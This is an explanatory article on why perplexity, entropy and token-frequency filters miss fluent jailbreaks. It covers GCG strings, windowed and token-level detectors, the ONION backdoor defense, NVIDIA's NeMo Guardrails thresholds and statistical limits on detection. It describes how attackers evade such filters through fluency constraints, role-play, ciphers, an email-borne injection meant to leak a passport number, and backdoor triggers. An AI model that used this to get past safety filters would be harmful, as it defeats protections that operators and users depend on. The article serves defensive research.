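# Why entropy, perplexity and token-frequency filters fail against natural-looking attacks

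## What surface-statistics detectors measure and assume

A surface-statistics detector filters inputs using numbers computed from their form, such as how often their words occur or how predictable their text is, rather than their meaning. Engineers have long used such filters against junk mail and malicious programs. Since 2023, researchers have also tested them as guards for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past such safeguards and obtain an answer that the model would normally refuse.

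Surface statistics measure features such as how predictable text is, so they can easily flag one jailbreak and hardly distinguish another with the same purpose from ordinary traffic. One user might ask for instructions the model should withhold, then add a string of word fragments, stray brackets and punctuation that a program selected because it makes the model comply. A person would notice the string at once, and a tool that measures predictability would give it an extreme score. Another user might seek the same information with a paragraph of correct English, such as a scene from a story whose characters need it. This version is hard to detect because its spelling, vocabulary and grammar match those of countless harmless requests.

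### Tokens, perplexity and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, show how these add up to a probability for a whole text. By the chain rule, one multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

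$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The product shrinks as the text grows, so on this measure a long, sensible letter would look stranger than a short burst of nonsense. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

High perplexity means the text is surprising. Jurafsky and Martin also interpret perplexity as a weighted count of the options at each step. A perplexity of 4 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as draws from four equally likely tokens.

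Suppose a model gives the tokens "Thank", "you", "very" and "much" the invented probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The calculation is easier in bits. A token of probability 1/8 carries 3 bits of surprise and one of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, so the four tokens average 2 bits, and two to the power of 2 is 4. If "gravel" replaces "much" and has a probability of 1 in 131,072, which is 17 bits, the average rises to 6 bits and this one unlikely token multiplies the perplexity by sixteen, to 64.

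The same token raises perplexity much less in a longer text. If "gravel" appears among 39 other tokens that average 2 bits each, the perplexity of the whole text is about 5.2, compared with 4 without it. This is why some filters use windowed perplexity, which scores short stretches of a text separately.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and used them to score the same 1.5 million words of unseen text. A model that used only word frequencies gave a perplexity of 962. One that also used the preceding word gave 170, and one that used the two preceding words gave 109. The first model is, in effect, a token-frequency filter. It ignores word order, so a sentence and a random shuffle of its words get the same score. Neural language models use much longer contexts, so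 a filter built on one can respond to broken grammar and sudden changes of subject as well as rare words.

Entropy measures something slightly different: how uncertain the model is before the next token arrives. For a vocabulary $V$, the next-token entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v\in V}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log_2 p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the formula uses base-2 logarithms. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the formula with a race between eight horses. If all eight are equally likely to attract a bet, the entropy is 3 bits. If half the bets go to one horse and most of the rest to two or three others, it falls to 2 bits. In the "gravel" example, the entropy at the fourth position is the same whichever word appears there, because the model computes it from "Thank you very" alone. The odd word can change the entropy only at later positions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues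 (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector based on such changes. Malware analysts apply the same formula to byte frequencies in a file.

### From a score to a decision

To turn any of these numbers into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold $\tau$. The detector then flags an input $x$ if its score $s(x)$ exceeds $\tau$, and otherwise lets it through.

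*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) sets its perplexity threshold at the highest value of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request in that collection passes the filter by design. This was a sensible choice, because the model's own training is supposed to handle plain requests and the filter only had to catch the gibberish that defeats that training. But it means the filter tests for strange text, and catches harmful prompts only when they are also strange.

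A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Jain and colleagues ran their filter on ordinary instructions using five different models and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of them on average, or 8.9 percent with the windowed version. Rates for individual models ranged from under 3 percent to 11 percent. They considered losing one harmless query in ten untenable for a filter that simply discards what it flags. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, traced false positives to prompts that were very short or contained program code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Some of these prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks did. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more attacks through, and no threshold eliminates both errors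 while the scores of harmless prompts and attacks overlap.

Error rates should also be judged against how rare attacks are. Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled a stream of 17,297 prompts in which 724, or 4.2 percent, were attacks, a share meant to resemble the rate of unsafe inputs in real logs. If a filter caught all 724 and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the rest, it would raise about 1,040 false alarms, so most of the prompts it flagged would be harmless.

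Researchers compare detectors across all thresholds using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an equivalent definition for detectors of unusual inputs, as the chance that a randomly chosen unusual input outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. In attack detection, the unusual inputs are the attacks. If three attacks score 900, 64 and 5, and three harmless prompts score 30, 6 and 4, the attack scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that the AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other. Chatbots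 normally receive far more harmless prompts than attacks, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce an overwhelming number of false alarms.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain a response the model should have refused, so an attack that gets past the filter but that the model then refuses counts as a failure. The rate depends heavily on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that sent harmful requests repeatedly without changing them. The success rate was 100 percent when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50 percent when another language model graded the content of the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the judge in such tests as an often highly imperfect stand-in for the testers' criteria.

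A success rate also needs a baseline, because models sometimes answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Across eight models, Maple and colleagues found unsafe responses to 11.08 percent of plain requests and to 18.65 percent of the same requests in jailbreak form. The attacks account for only the difference, about 7.6 percentage points, so reporting the larger figure alone would overstate their effect.

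### The shared assumption

All these detectors depend on a claim about where attacks fall. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey of the field, put it in general form: normal data occur in the high-probability regions of a statistical model, and anomalies occur in the low-probability regions. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, write the set of anomalies as

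$$\mathcal{A}=\{x : p^{+}(x)\le\tau\}$$

where $p^{+}$ is the probability density of normal inputs. A perplexity filter follows the same recipe, with a language model in the place of $p^{+}$ and an adjustment for length.

The claim combines two assumptions that can fail separately. The first, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, is that ordinary inputs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. When it fails, the detector flags harmless users, such as people who paste in code or write in Finnish to a filter built around English. The second is that attacks lie outside that small part, and when it fails, the detector misses them. The concentration assumption concerns only normal data, so it does not imply that malicious inputs are rare. A harmful prompt in fluent English may not be an anomaly at all by the definition above.

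Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level anomalies from semantic ones. Low-level anomalies differ from normal data in fine detail, such as a typing error in a word or a cut in the weave of a carpet. Semantic anomalies differ in what they are about, and they can be very close to normal data in raw measurements. A dog may resemble a particular cat in fur and colour more than that cat resembles other breeds, so a detector that compares pixels will struggle to pick out the dog. Perplexity is a much richer measurement than a comparison of pixels, but it still measures how expected the words are, and people can ask for dangerous things in entirely expected words.

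Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested perplexity filtering on attacks designed to read fluently and harmless prompts chosen to match their perplexities. Across six models, the AUROC of whole-prompt perplexity was between 0.46 and 0.51. The matching guaranteed a result near 0.5, so it doesn't estimate how such filters perform on real traffic. It does show that whole-prompt perplexity can't distinguish attacks from harmless prompts when their perplexities coincide.

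### Three kinds of attacker

Whether attacks fall in the rare region depends on who produces them, so published results are hard to interpret without knowing which attacker the experimenters assumed.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known early method for producing unnatural attack strings, searches for tokens that make a model comply. Its basic version does not reward readability, so it tends to produce gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas generated over 1,400 prompts with it and found that nearly 90 percent had a perplexity above 1,000. The detectors' shared assumption holds almost perfectly for such attacks. The excellent early detection rates are real, but they apply to attackers who were not trying to avoid detection.

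An adaptive attacker knows or guesses that a filter is there and designs the attack to pass it, usually by adding a fluency constraint, which requires the text to also score as ordinary language. In 2009, Chandola and colleagues listed this among the basic difficulties of anomaly detection, noting that malicious adversaries adapt so that their actions appear normal. Jain and colleagues call the setting white-box when the attacker knows every part of the defense, and gray-box when key parts, such as the detection model, stay secret. The defender hopes that making the text pass the filter will stop it from working on the model. Whether this happens depends on how good the attacker's search methods are, and can change as they improve.

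Other attackers wrote jailbreaks by hand, as role-play or invented scenarios, without considering perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found that 79 such prompts scored much like regular text. Their trained classifier caught nearly all the machine-generated strings but missed all 23 handwritten prompts in its test set. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) call a jailbreak semantic when it is fluent, has a perplexity in the ordinary range, and contains no short stretch of text whose removal would stop it from working. They took most of their examples from jailbreaks already in public circulation and optimized none of them against a defense.

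Attacks written in ordinary prose call for a different remedy than adaptive attacks. A defender can hope to make adaptation harder by adding constraints, since each one narrows the attacker's search. These constraints don't hinder an attacker who simply writes ordinary prose, because that attacker runs no search and may not even know that a filter exists.

This problem is older than language models. When spam filters score messages by their words, senders can respond by choosing words that are common in legitimate mail. Malware authors "pack" programs, compressing or encrypting the code until it runs, which tends to make the bytes look random. Because some scanners flag randomness, malware authors have a reason to pack programs in ways that look less random. Hiding a message in an image disturbs the statistics of its pixels, so designers of hiding schemes look for the changes that disturb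 them least.

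## How text filters catch unnatural attack strings

The simplest text filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity, measured over the whole prompt, exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas tested this design in detail in 2023. The problems they had with it help explain why other filters score shorter stretches of text, single tokens or single words.

### One score for the whole prompt

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score 1,407 GCG prompts, 79 handwritten jailbreaks aimed at GPT-4, and about 175,000 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from seven collections, which included chat logs, reading-comprehension questions, scientific problems and requests about Python code. They classed a prompt as an attack by its purpose, even if it would have failed, because operators want to know about malicious users either way.

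About one in ten GCG prompts did not score above 1,000. Some of these weren't really attacks because they still ended in the placeholder text from which the search starts, and they scored below 18. All the genuine attacks scored above 200.

To compare filters, Alon and Kamfonas used the F2 score. It combines recall $R$, which is the detection rate, with precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

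$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

With this weighting, a missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm. The study tested two fixed thresholds. It also tested a classifier, built from many small decision trees, that used both perplexity and the prompt's length in tokens.

| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, handwritten attacks excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
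| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best single threshold turned out to be 997, so no other cutoff would have brought the plain filter close to the classifier.

The classifier scored 94.2 percent overall but missed all 23 handwritten attacks in the test set. Those attacks have perplexities similar to those of ordinary prompts. The overall score stayed high because the test set also held 359 genuine machine-generated attacks, of which the classifier caught 355. With the proportions reversed, it would have scored very badly. (Alon and Kamfonas write that all the missed attacks were handwritten, but their table lists four machine-generated ones, and the F2 scores fit the table.) Together, the scores and the table's counts allow for only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts.

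### Why harmless prompts score high, and why length helps

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is relative to the scoring model's training data. GPT-2 learned mostly from English web pages, so it gives low probabilities to Finnish words, variable names that programmers invent, and the symbols in equations, even though people who work with such text would find it normal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues add technical documentation and specialist jargon to the list. Misspellings have a similar effect because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, often splits a misspelled word into fragments that rarely follow one another.

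Short prompts score high for a different reason. The first token of a prompt has no context, so a model can hardly predict it. A paragraph has dozens of easier tokens to bring the average down, but a three-word prompt has almost none. Some one-word messages in the chat logs, such as "yes" and "thanks", produced no perplexity value. They make sense as replies, but Alon and Kamfonas scored each message without the conversation around it.

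Considering prompt length as well as perplexity helped because the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were often very short, whereas a GCG attack contains a full request plus a long string. A perplexity of 3,000 is therefore weak evidence of an attack in a three-token prompt but strong evidence in a forty-token one, and a fixed perplexity threshold treats both the same.

*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the experiment and traced the pattern to the averaging inside perplexity. Suppose that a request has $t_r$ tokens and the attack string after it has $t_s$, and that the request barely affects how predictable the string is. Then the logarithm of the total perplexity is a weighted average:

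$$\ln \mathrm{PPL}(r+s)\approx\frac{t_r\ln \mathrm{PPL}(r)+t_s\ln \mathrm{PPL}(s)}{t_r+t_s}$$

If a 15-token request with a perplexity of 10 is followed by a 30-token string with a perplexity of 25,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 1,800, well above Alon and Kamfonas's threshold. If the request has 300 tokens instead, the same string raises the perplexity to only about 20, which is normal for English prose. In the post, points for attacks simulated from four quantities, the typical length and perplexity of the request and of the string, fell almost exactly on the real ones.

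This makes the classifier's success look narrower. When attack strings all have similar lengths and the requests before them are short, the attacks fall along a thin diagonal band on a plot of perplexity against length, which a classifier can learn. But the band partly reflects how the researchers generated their attacks. The post's collection included much longer GCG prompts, and as these approached 1,000 tokens, they became hard to tell from the same prompts without attack strings.

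### Scoring short stretches

A windowed perplexity filter avoids this dilution by flagging a prompt if the perplexity of any short stretch exceeds the threshold. Jain and colleagues used windows of ten tokens and, as with their whole-prompt filter, used AdvBench to set the threshold.

Because the filter judges a text by its worst-scoring window, it can wrongly flag long harmless texts. A ten-page report has hundreds of windows, and a single web address, chemical formula or line of code may be enough to get it flagged. A wide window still lets ordinary words partly dilute an attack string's score, while a narrow one gives a noisy score because it averages so few tokens. If the windows don't overlap, an attack string can also straddle a boundary, so that ordinary words dilute each half. Overlapping windows avoid this but produce more scores, each of which could set off a false alarm.

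*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports a test of perplexity filtering on overlapping ten-token windows. The highest and average window scores varied so much between texts that any threshold would have produced many errors. The BEAST attack used in the test raised the highest window score in only 2 of 21 texts. The paper recommends perplexity filtering only alongside other defenses.

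Google's researchers had more success against gibberish, though their filter still missed some of it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, hoping that an AI assistant will read it and send out the user's passport number. The researchers used a filter meant to catch sudden spikes in perplexity within a prompt, and set its threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless inputs. They tested it on attacks that had not been optimized to evade it. Against an attack that relies on random-looking tokens, the filter caught 75 percent of attempts on one version of Gemini 1.5 and 68.75 percent on another. It caught none of the attempts from two other methods, Actor Critic and TAP.

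Even for random-looking tokens, the detection rates are well below the near-perfect figures from Alon and Kamfonas's classifier. This may be partly because Google's researchers used spam emails as their harmless examples. Spam is probably messier than textbook questions, and messy harmless text forces the threshold up.

### Labeling each token

A window locates the strange text only roughly. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to mark it exactly by giving each token in the prompt a label $c_i$, which is 0 for normal text and 1 for part of an attack string.

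Their method compares two explanations for each token. If the token is normal, its probability $p_{0,i}$ is whatever the language model assigns to it in context. If it belongs to an attack, the method treats it as a random draw from all printable tokens, so its probability $p_{1,i}$ is one divided by their number. Real attack strings aren't uniformly random, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, but the search that produces them is too complicated to model. The method then chooses the labels that minimize

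$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(1-c_i)\ln\frac{1}{p_{0,i}}+c_i\ln\frac{1}{p_{1,i}}\right]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|+\mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The bracketed term fits each label to its own token. The $\lambda$ term adds a penalty each time the label changes from one token to the next, which favors unbroken runs of the same label. The $\mu$ term sets the method's baseline tendency to label tokens as part of an attack.

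The penalty for changing labels lets the method distinguish a rare word from an attack. Suppose there are 50,000 printable tokens and the settings are the defaults from the experiments, $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=-1$. The word "gravel" in the earlier example had a probability of 1 in 131,072, which is lower than 1 in 50,000, so labeling it as part of an attack would lower the total by about 2 before any penalty. But if "gravel" is in the middle of a normal sentence, the label has to change from 0 to 1 and back, which adds 40, so the word keeps its normal label. Twenty such tokens in a row at the end of a prompt would lower the total by about 39 and require only one label change, which adds 20, so the method flags the whole run.

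When $\lambda$ is zero, the method judges each token alone, but as $\lambda$ gets very high, all tokens must share one label and the method becomes a whole-prompt filter. Dynamic programming finds the best labels in one forward and one backward pass through the prompt, so the labeling step adds little computation. Hu and colleagues also built a version that gives each token a probability of being part of an attack, and the whole prompt a probability of containing one. Both versions ignore how surprising the first token is, because the method otherwise often flagged it by mistake.

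Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG strings attached and 107 without. It classified all 214 correctly with each of eight scoring models, from the smallest GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary processor, to a version of Meta's Llama 2 about a hundred times larger. The larger models mainly helped find where the string began and ended. With the smallest model and default settings, about 89 percent of the tokens the method flagged belonged to the attack, and it flagged 98 percent of the attack's tokens.

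The perfect score on this test doesn't show that the method can handle code, mathematics or foreign languages, because the 107 prompts without attack strings were all plain English requests. Alon and Kamfonas had trouble with those other kinds of input. Like an attack string, a page of Python or a paragraph of Finnish is an unbroken run of tokens that an English-trained model predicts poorly, so the penalty for changing labels doesn't protect it from being flagged. Hu and colleagues state that the method assumes attack strings have high perplexity and come in continuous runs, and that it may need revision if attackers start generating them differently.

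### Removing the odd word out

An older design repairs the input instead of rejecting it. Qi and colleagues developed it to defend against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. For example, a film-review classifier might label every review containing a certain meaningless word as positive. The defender doesn't know the word, but it will usually look out of place in a sentence.

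Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for it by deleting words one at a time. Their filter computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the full sentence with GPT-2, and then the perplexity $p_i$ of the sentence without word $i$. The word's suspicion score is the difference:

$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

Suppose the sentence "The soup was brolk excellent" has a perplexity of 900. Removing "brolk" might lower it to 80, and that drop of 820 is the word's score. Removing "soup" might raise it to 950, for a score of −50. The filter deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model. Checking a twenty-word sentence requires 21 perplexity calculations, so this method takes far more computation than calculating the perplexity of the whole sentence once.

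Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five backdoor attacks on two kinds of text classifier, using film reviews, tweets and news articles. On average, ONION cut the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points and the classifiers' accuracy on normal text by about one point. Averaging their results by type of trigger shows that it worked better against inserted words, cutting the success rate by about 62 points, than against an inserted sentence, where the cut was about 38. This difference fits ONION's design, since deleting one word from a fluent inserted sentence leaves the rest in place and may even make the text less fluent.

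In an experiment on film reviews, ONION failed to delete the trigger from 222 of the 912 reviews that contained one, and the attack succeeded on all 222. On the other 690, the success rate fell to 18 percent. The filter also deleted an average of 0.63 harmless words from each normal review, most of them rare. Qi and colleagues consider these deletions unimportant, because accuracy didn't fall steadily as the number of deleted words rose. But the classifier was right about 90 percent of the reviews that lost no words and only 83 percent of those that lost one. The deletions may have caused some of this gap, or reviews with unusual words may be harder to classify.

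ONION has little to remove when the trigger isn't a word. In *Hidden Killer* (2021), the trigger was a grammatical structure, and the attack remained nearly as effective after filtering. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that several newer backdoors still succeeded in 97.8 to 100 percent of cases on some tasks.

### Counting instead of predicting

An n-gram filter computes perplexity from counts of how often each short sequence of tokens occurs in a large body of text, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) does. It takes little compute because it doesn't run a neural network, and anyone can check which sequence caused a high score. But it uses only a few neighboring tokens at a time, so it can miss an abrupt change of subject.

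Some attackers disguise a request with a cipher or reversed spelling, because a capable model may still understand text that its safety filter can't interpret. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes an even simpler check for these prompts, which divides the number of characters by the number of tokens. Tokenizers give common strings their own token and build everything else from short pieces, so encoded text needs more tokens. In one example, a 613-character English passage took 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token), while the same passage in a simple cipher took 294 (2.1 per token). The check classifies a prompt as encoded if it falls below a threshold of roughly 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer.

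Zychlinski and Kainan encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways each and tested the rule with the tokenizers of four widely used models. The rule distinguished encoded text from normal text with 99.7 to 99.9 percent accuracy and worked on passages as short as three tokens. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the two groups. For partly encoded prompts, Zychlinski and Kainan slide a five-token window along the text, much as a windowed perplexity filter does.

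The rule failed on Chinese and Arabic, where normal text also averages few characters per token. To fix this, Zychlinski and Kainan added GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. Decoding these tokens separately produces more characters than the original text contains. The filter can use this excess to recognize the script and avoid treating normal Chinese as a cipher. They did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

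The accuracy figures measure how well the rule detects encoding, not attacks. A programmer who pastes an encoded file into a chatbot to ask what it contains would probably trigger the rule, and a harmful request in plain English would pass.

### What a shipped filter does

Some products also include perplexity filters. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open library for adding safety checks to language-model applications, has two, both using a larger version of GPT-2. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents them as a fast alternative to having a language model examine every prompt, and one that needs little compute.

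One rule for catching GCG-style strings computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a prompt and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* reports that this catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and wrongly flags 0.04 percent of harmless prompts. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guarantees that only one falls below it, so the detection figure isn't an independent result.

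The other rule does nearly the opposite and flags long text that is easy to predict. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. A prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is flagged, while one with a length of 200 and a perplexity of 2,000 scores 0.1 and passes. This suits handwritten jailbreaks, which are often several paragraphs of fluent role-play, but many harmless prompts are also long and fluent. NVIDIA reports that the rule catches 31.19 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.44 percent of other prompts. If 4.2 percent of prompts were attacks, as in the stream that Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled, it would raise more than five false alarms for every attack it caught.

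NVIDIA found that many of the false alarms came from prompts that resemble the standing instructions developers write for a model. It considers the length rule generally safe for simple question answering. It intends both rules for English only and warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. In NVIDIA's recommended setup, which runs the checks on a separate server, the checks averaged 115 milliseconds per prompt with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one. The library also supports NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, a model trained to recognize jailbreaks.

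## Why the gap between attack text and ordinary text can close

NVIDIA has one perplexity rule for surprising text and another for long, predictable text, and the two suit different attackers. According to statistical theory, the right rule depends on the attacker, and no rule can achieve much once attacks get scores similar to those of ordinary text.

### The missing half of the comparison

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary user sends the exact text $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that an attacker does. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, identifies the best test between two such explanations. Among all tests with the same false positive rate, none has a higher detection rate than the one that flags the texts with the highest likelihood ratio:

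$$r(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Flagging a text $x$ adds $p(x)$ to the false positive rate and $q(x)$ to the detection rate. To detect the most attacks at a given false positive rate, a filter should start with the texts that have the highest ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. Suppose one role-play opening makes up 0.5 percent of ordinary prompts and 20 percent of attacks, for a ratio of 40. A recipe in Finnish makes up 0.001 percent of ordinary prompts and 0.0001 percent of attacks, for a ratio of 0.1. The best test flags the role-play long before the recipe, while a perplexity filter built on an English model would probably flag the recipe first.

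A perplexity filter estimates only one term of the ratio, using its language model to approximate $p$. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) traces this approach to a 1994 proposal by Bishop to treat $q$ as a constant. The ratio is then highest where $p$ is lowest, so among texts of the same length, the best test is to flag those with the highest perplexity. But a constant $q$ means that an attacker is equally likely to send any string of that length.

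In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that ranking inputs by $p$ alone gives the best possible AUROC under this assumption. Their derivation also shows that, in general, such a filter needs the ratio to depend only on $p$ and to fall as $p$ rises. An even spread of attacks is the simplest way to meet that condition. GCG strings are spread evenly enough for Hu and colleagues' random-token model to work, but fluent attacks are far from evenly spread because they all fall within the tiny fraction of strings that read as language.

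In a simple case from Zhang and Wischik, ordinary values follow a bell curve centered on zero, and a second source produces values from a much narrower bell curve with the same center. On average, the second source's values are more probable under the ordinary curve than ordinary values are. If the narrow curve is a tenth as wide and the false positive rate is 5 percent, flagging the values furthest from zero, the least probable ones, catches essentially nothing from the second source. Flagging the values closest to zero, where the likelihood ratio is highest, catches about 47 percent.

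The same problem occurs with images. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and it gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. They attributed this to the house-number pictures having roughly the same average values but varying less, as in the narrow bell curve.

A defender can try to account for $q$ by collecting attacks and training a classifier, which in effect estimates the ratio. Alon and Kamfonas did this for GCG attacks, using perplexity and length. But the estimate is based on the attacks in the training set, and attackers can change $q$ afterward.

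### An upper limit on every detector

Even a defender who knew $p$ and $q$ exactly would face a limit. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,|Q(A)-P(A)|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same input. Whatever rule a detector uses, "the detector flags this input" is one such event. Its probability is the detection rate for attacks and the false positive rate for ordinary inputs, so

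$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive this bound and show that a likelihood-ratio test can reach it. They were studying how to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked on the same problem and point out that their own version of the limit holds for any two distributions. By their calculation, a detector that catches 90 percent of its targets with a 1 percent false positive rate needs a distance of at least 0.89. They also prove a limit on the AUROC:

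$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.5, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.875, and at 0.2 none can exceed 0.68.

A perplexity filter faces a tighter limit because it reduces each text to one number. According to the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about where the data came from. If $P_S$ and $Q_S$ are the distributions of the score for ordinary texts and attacks, then

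$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}\le\mathrm{TV}(P_S,Q_S)\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The second inequality holds because every set of scores corresponds to a set of texts, so any difference between the scores must already exist between the texts. But very different texts can share a score. For example, four tokens that carry 3, 1, 3 and 1 bits of surprise have a perplexity of 4, and so do four tokens that carry 2 bits each.

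To get past a filter as often as ordinary text does, attacks only have to match ordinary text on what the filter measures. For example, if every attack rhymed and no harmless prompt did, a reader could separate the two perfectly. But a perplexity filter would flag both at the same rate if their perplexities followed the same distribution. A filter that also uses length or windowed scores can detect some of the differences that perplexity misses, so the attacker then has to match the combination of measurements.

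In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) calculated how much an attacker must change to achieve such a match. In their model, the defender examines a long sequence but uses only its symbol frequencies, much as a token-frequency filter does. The attacker starts with a sequence from a different source and may alter it up to a limit on the average change per symbol. The "security margin" is the largest limit at which the defender can still reliably distinguish the sources, given a long enough sequence.

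This margin equals the earth mover distance, the smallest average change that turns one set of frequencies into the other. Suppose ordinary sequences contain 30 percent ones, the attacker's contain 70 percent ones, and each altered symbol counts as 1. The attacker has to alter 40 percent of the symbols, so the margin is 0.4. With a larger allowance, the attacker can match the frequencies, and longer sequences stop helping the defender. The margin is the same whether the defender knows the frequencies exactly or estimates them from samples. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) extends the analysis to an attacker who can alter sequences from both sources. If changes are measured by an ordinary distance, only the sum of the allowances for the two sources matters.

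A jailbreak's author faces a different constraint, because the altered text must still work on the model. A fixed penalty per token doesn't capture this, so the theory doesn't directly give a margin for language models. Research on hidden messages has related limits. Cachin's security measure compares the distributions of clean and message-carrying files, and the square root law concerns how much hidden data a file can safely carry.

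All these bounds apply even to a detector with unlimited computing time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some models respond to harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

### Two bell curves and a million prompts

Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and that attack scores follow another of the same width but with a higher average. For a 1 percent false positive rate, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. If the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the detection rate is

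$$\Phi(d-2.33)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its average. The table applies this filter to a million prompts, of which one in a thousand is an attack.

| Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | Detection rate | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 953 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
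| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 750 | 9,990 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 372 | 9,990 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 92 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |

An attacker can evade the filter most of the time without closing the gap completely. At a gap of two standard deviations, the filter misses 63 percent of attacks despite a respectable AUROC of 0.92, and at a gap of one it misses 91 percent.

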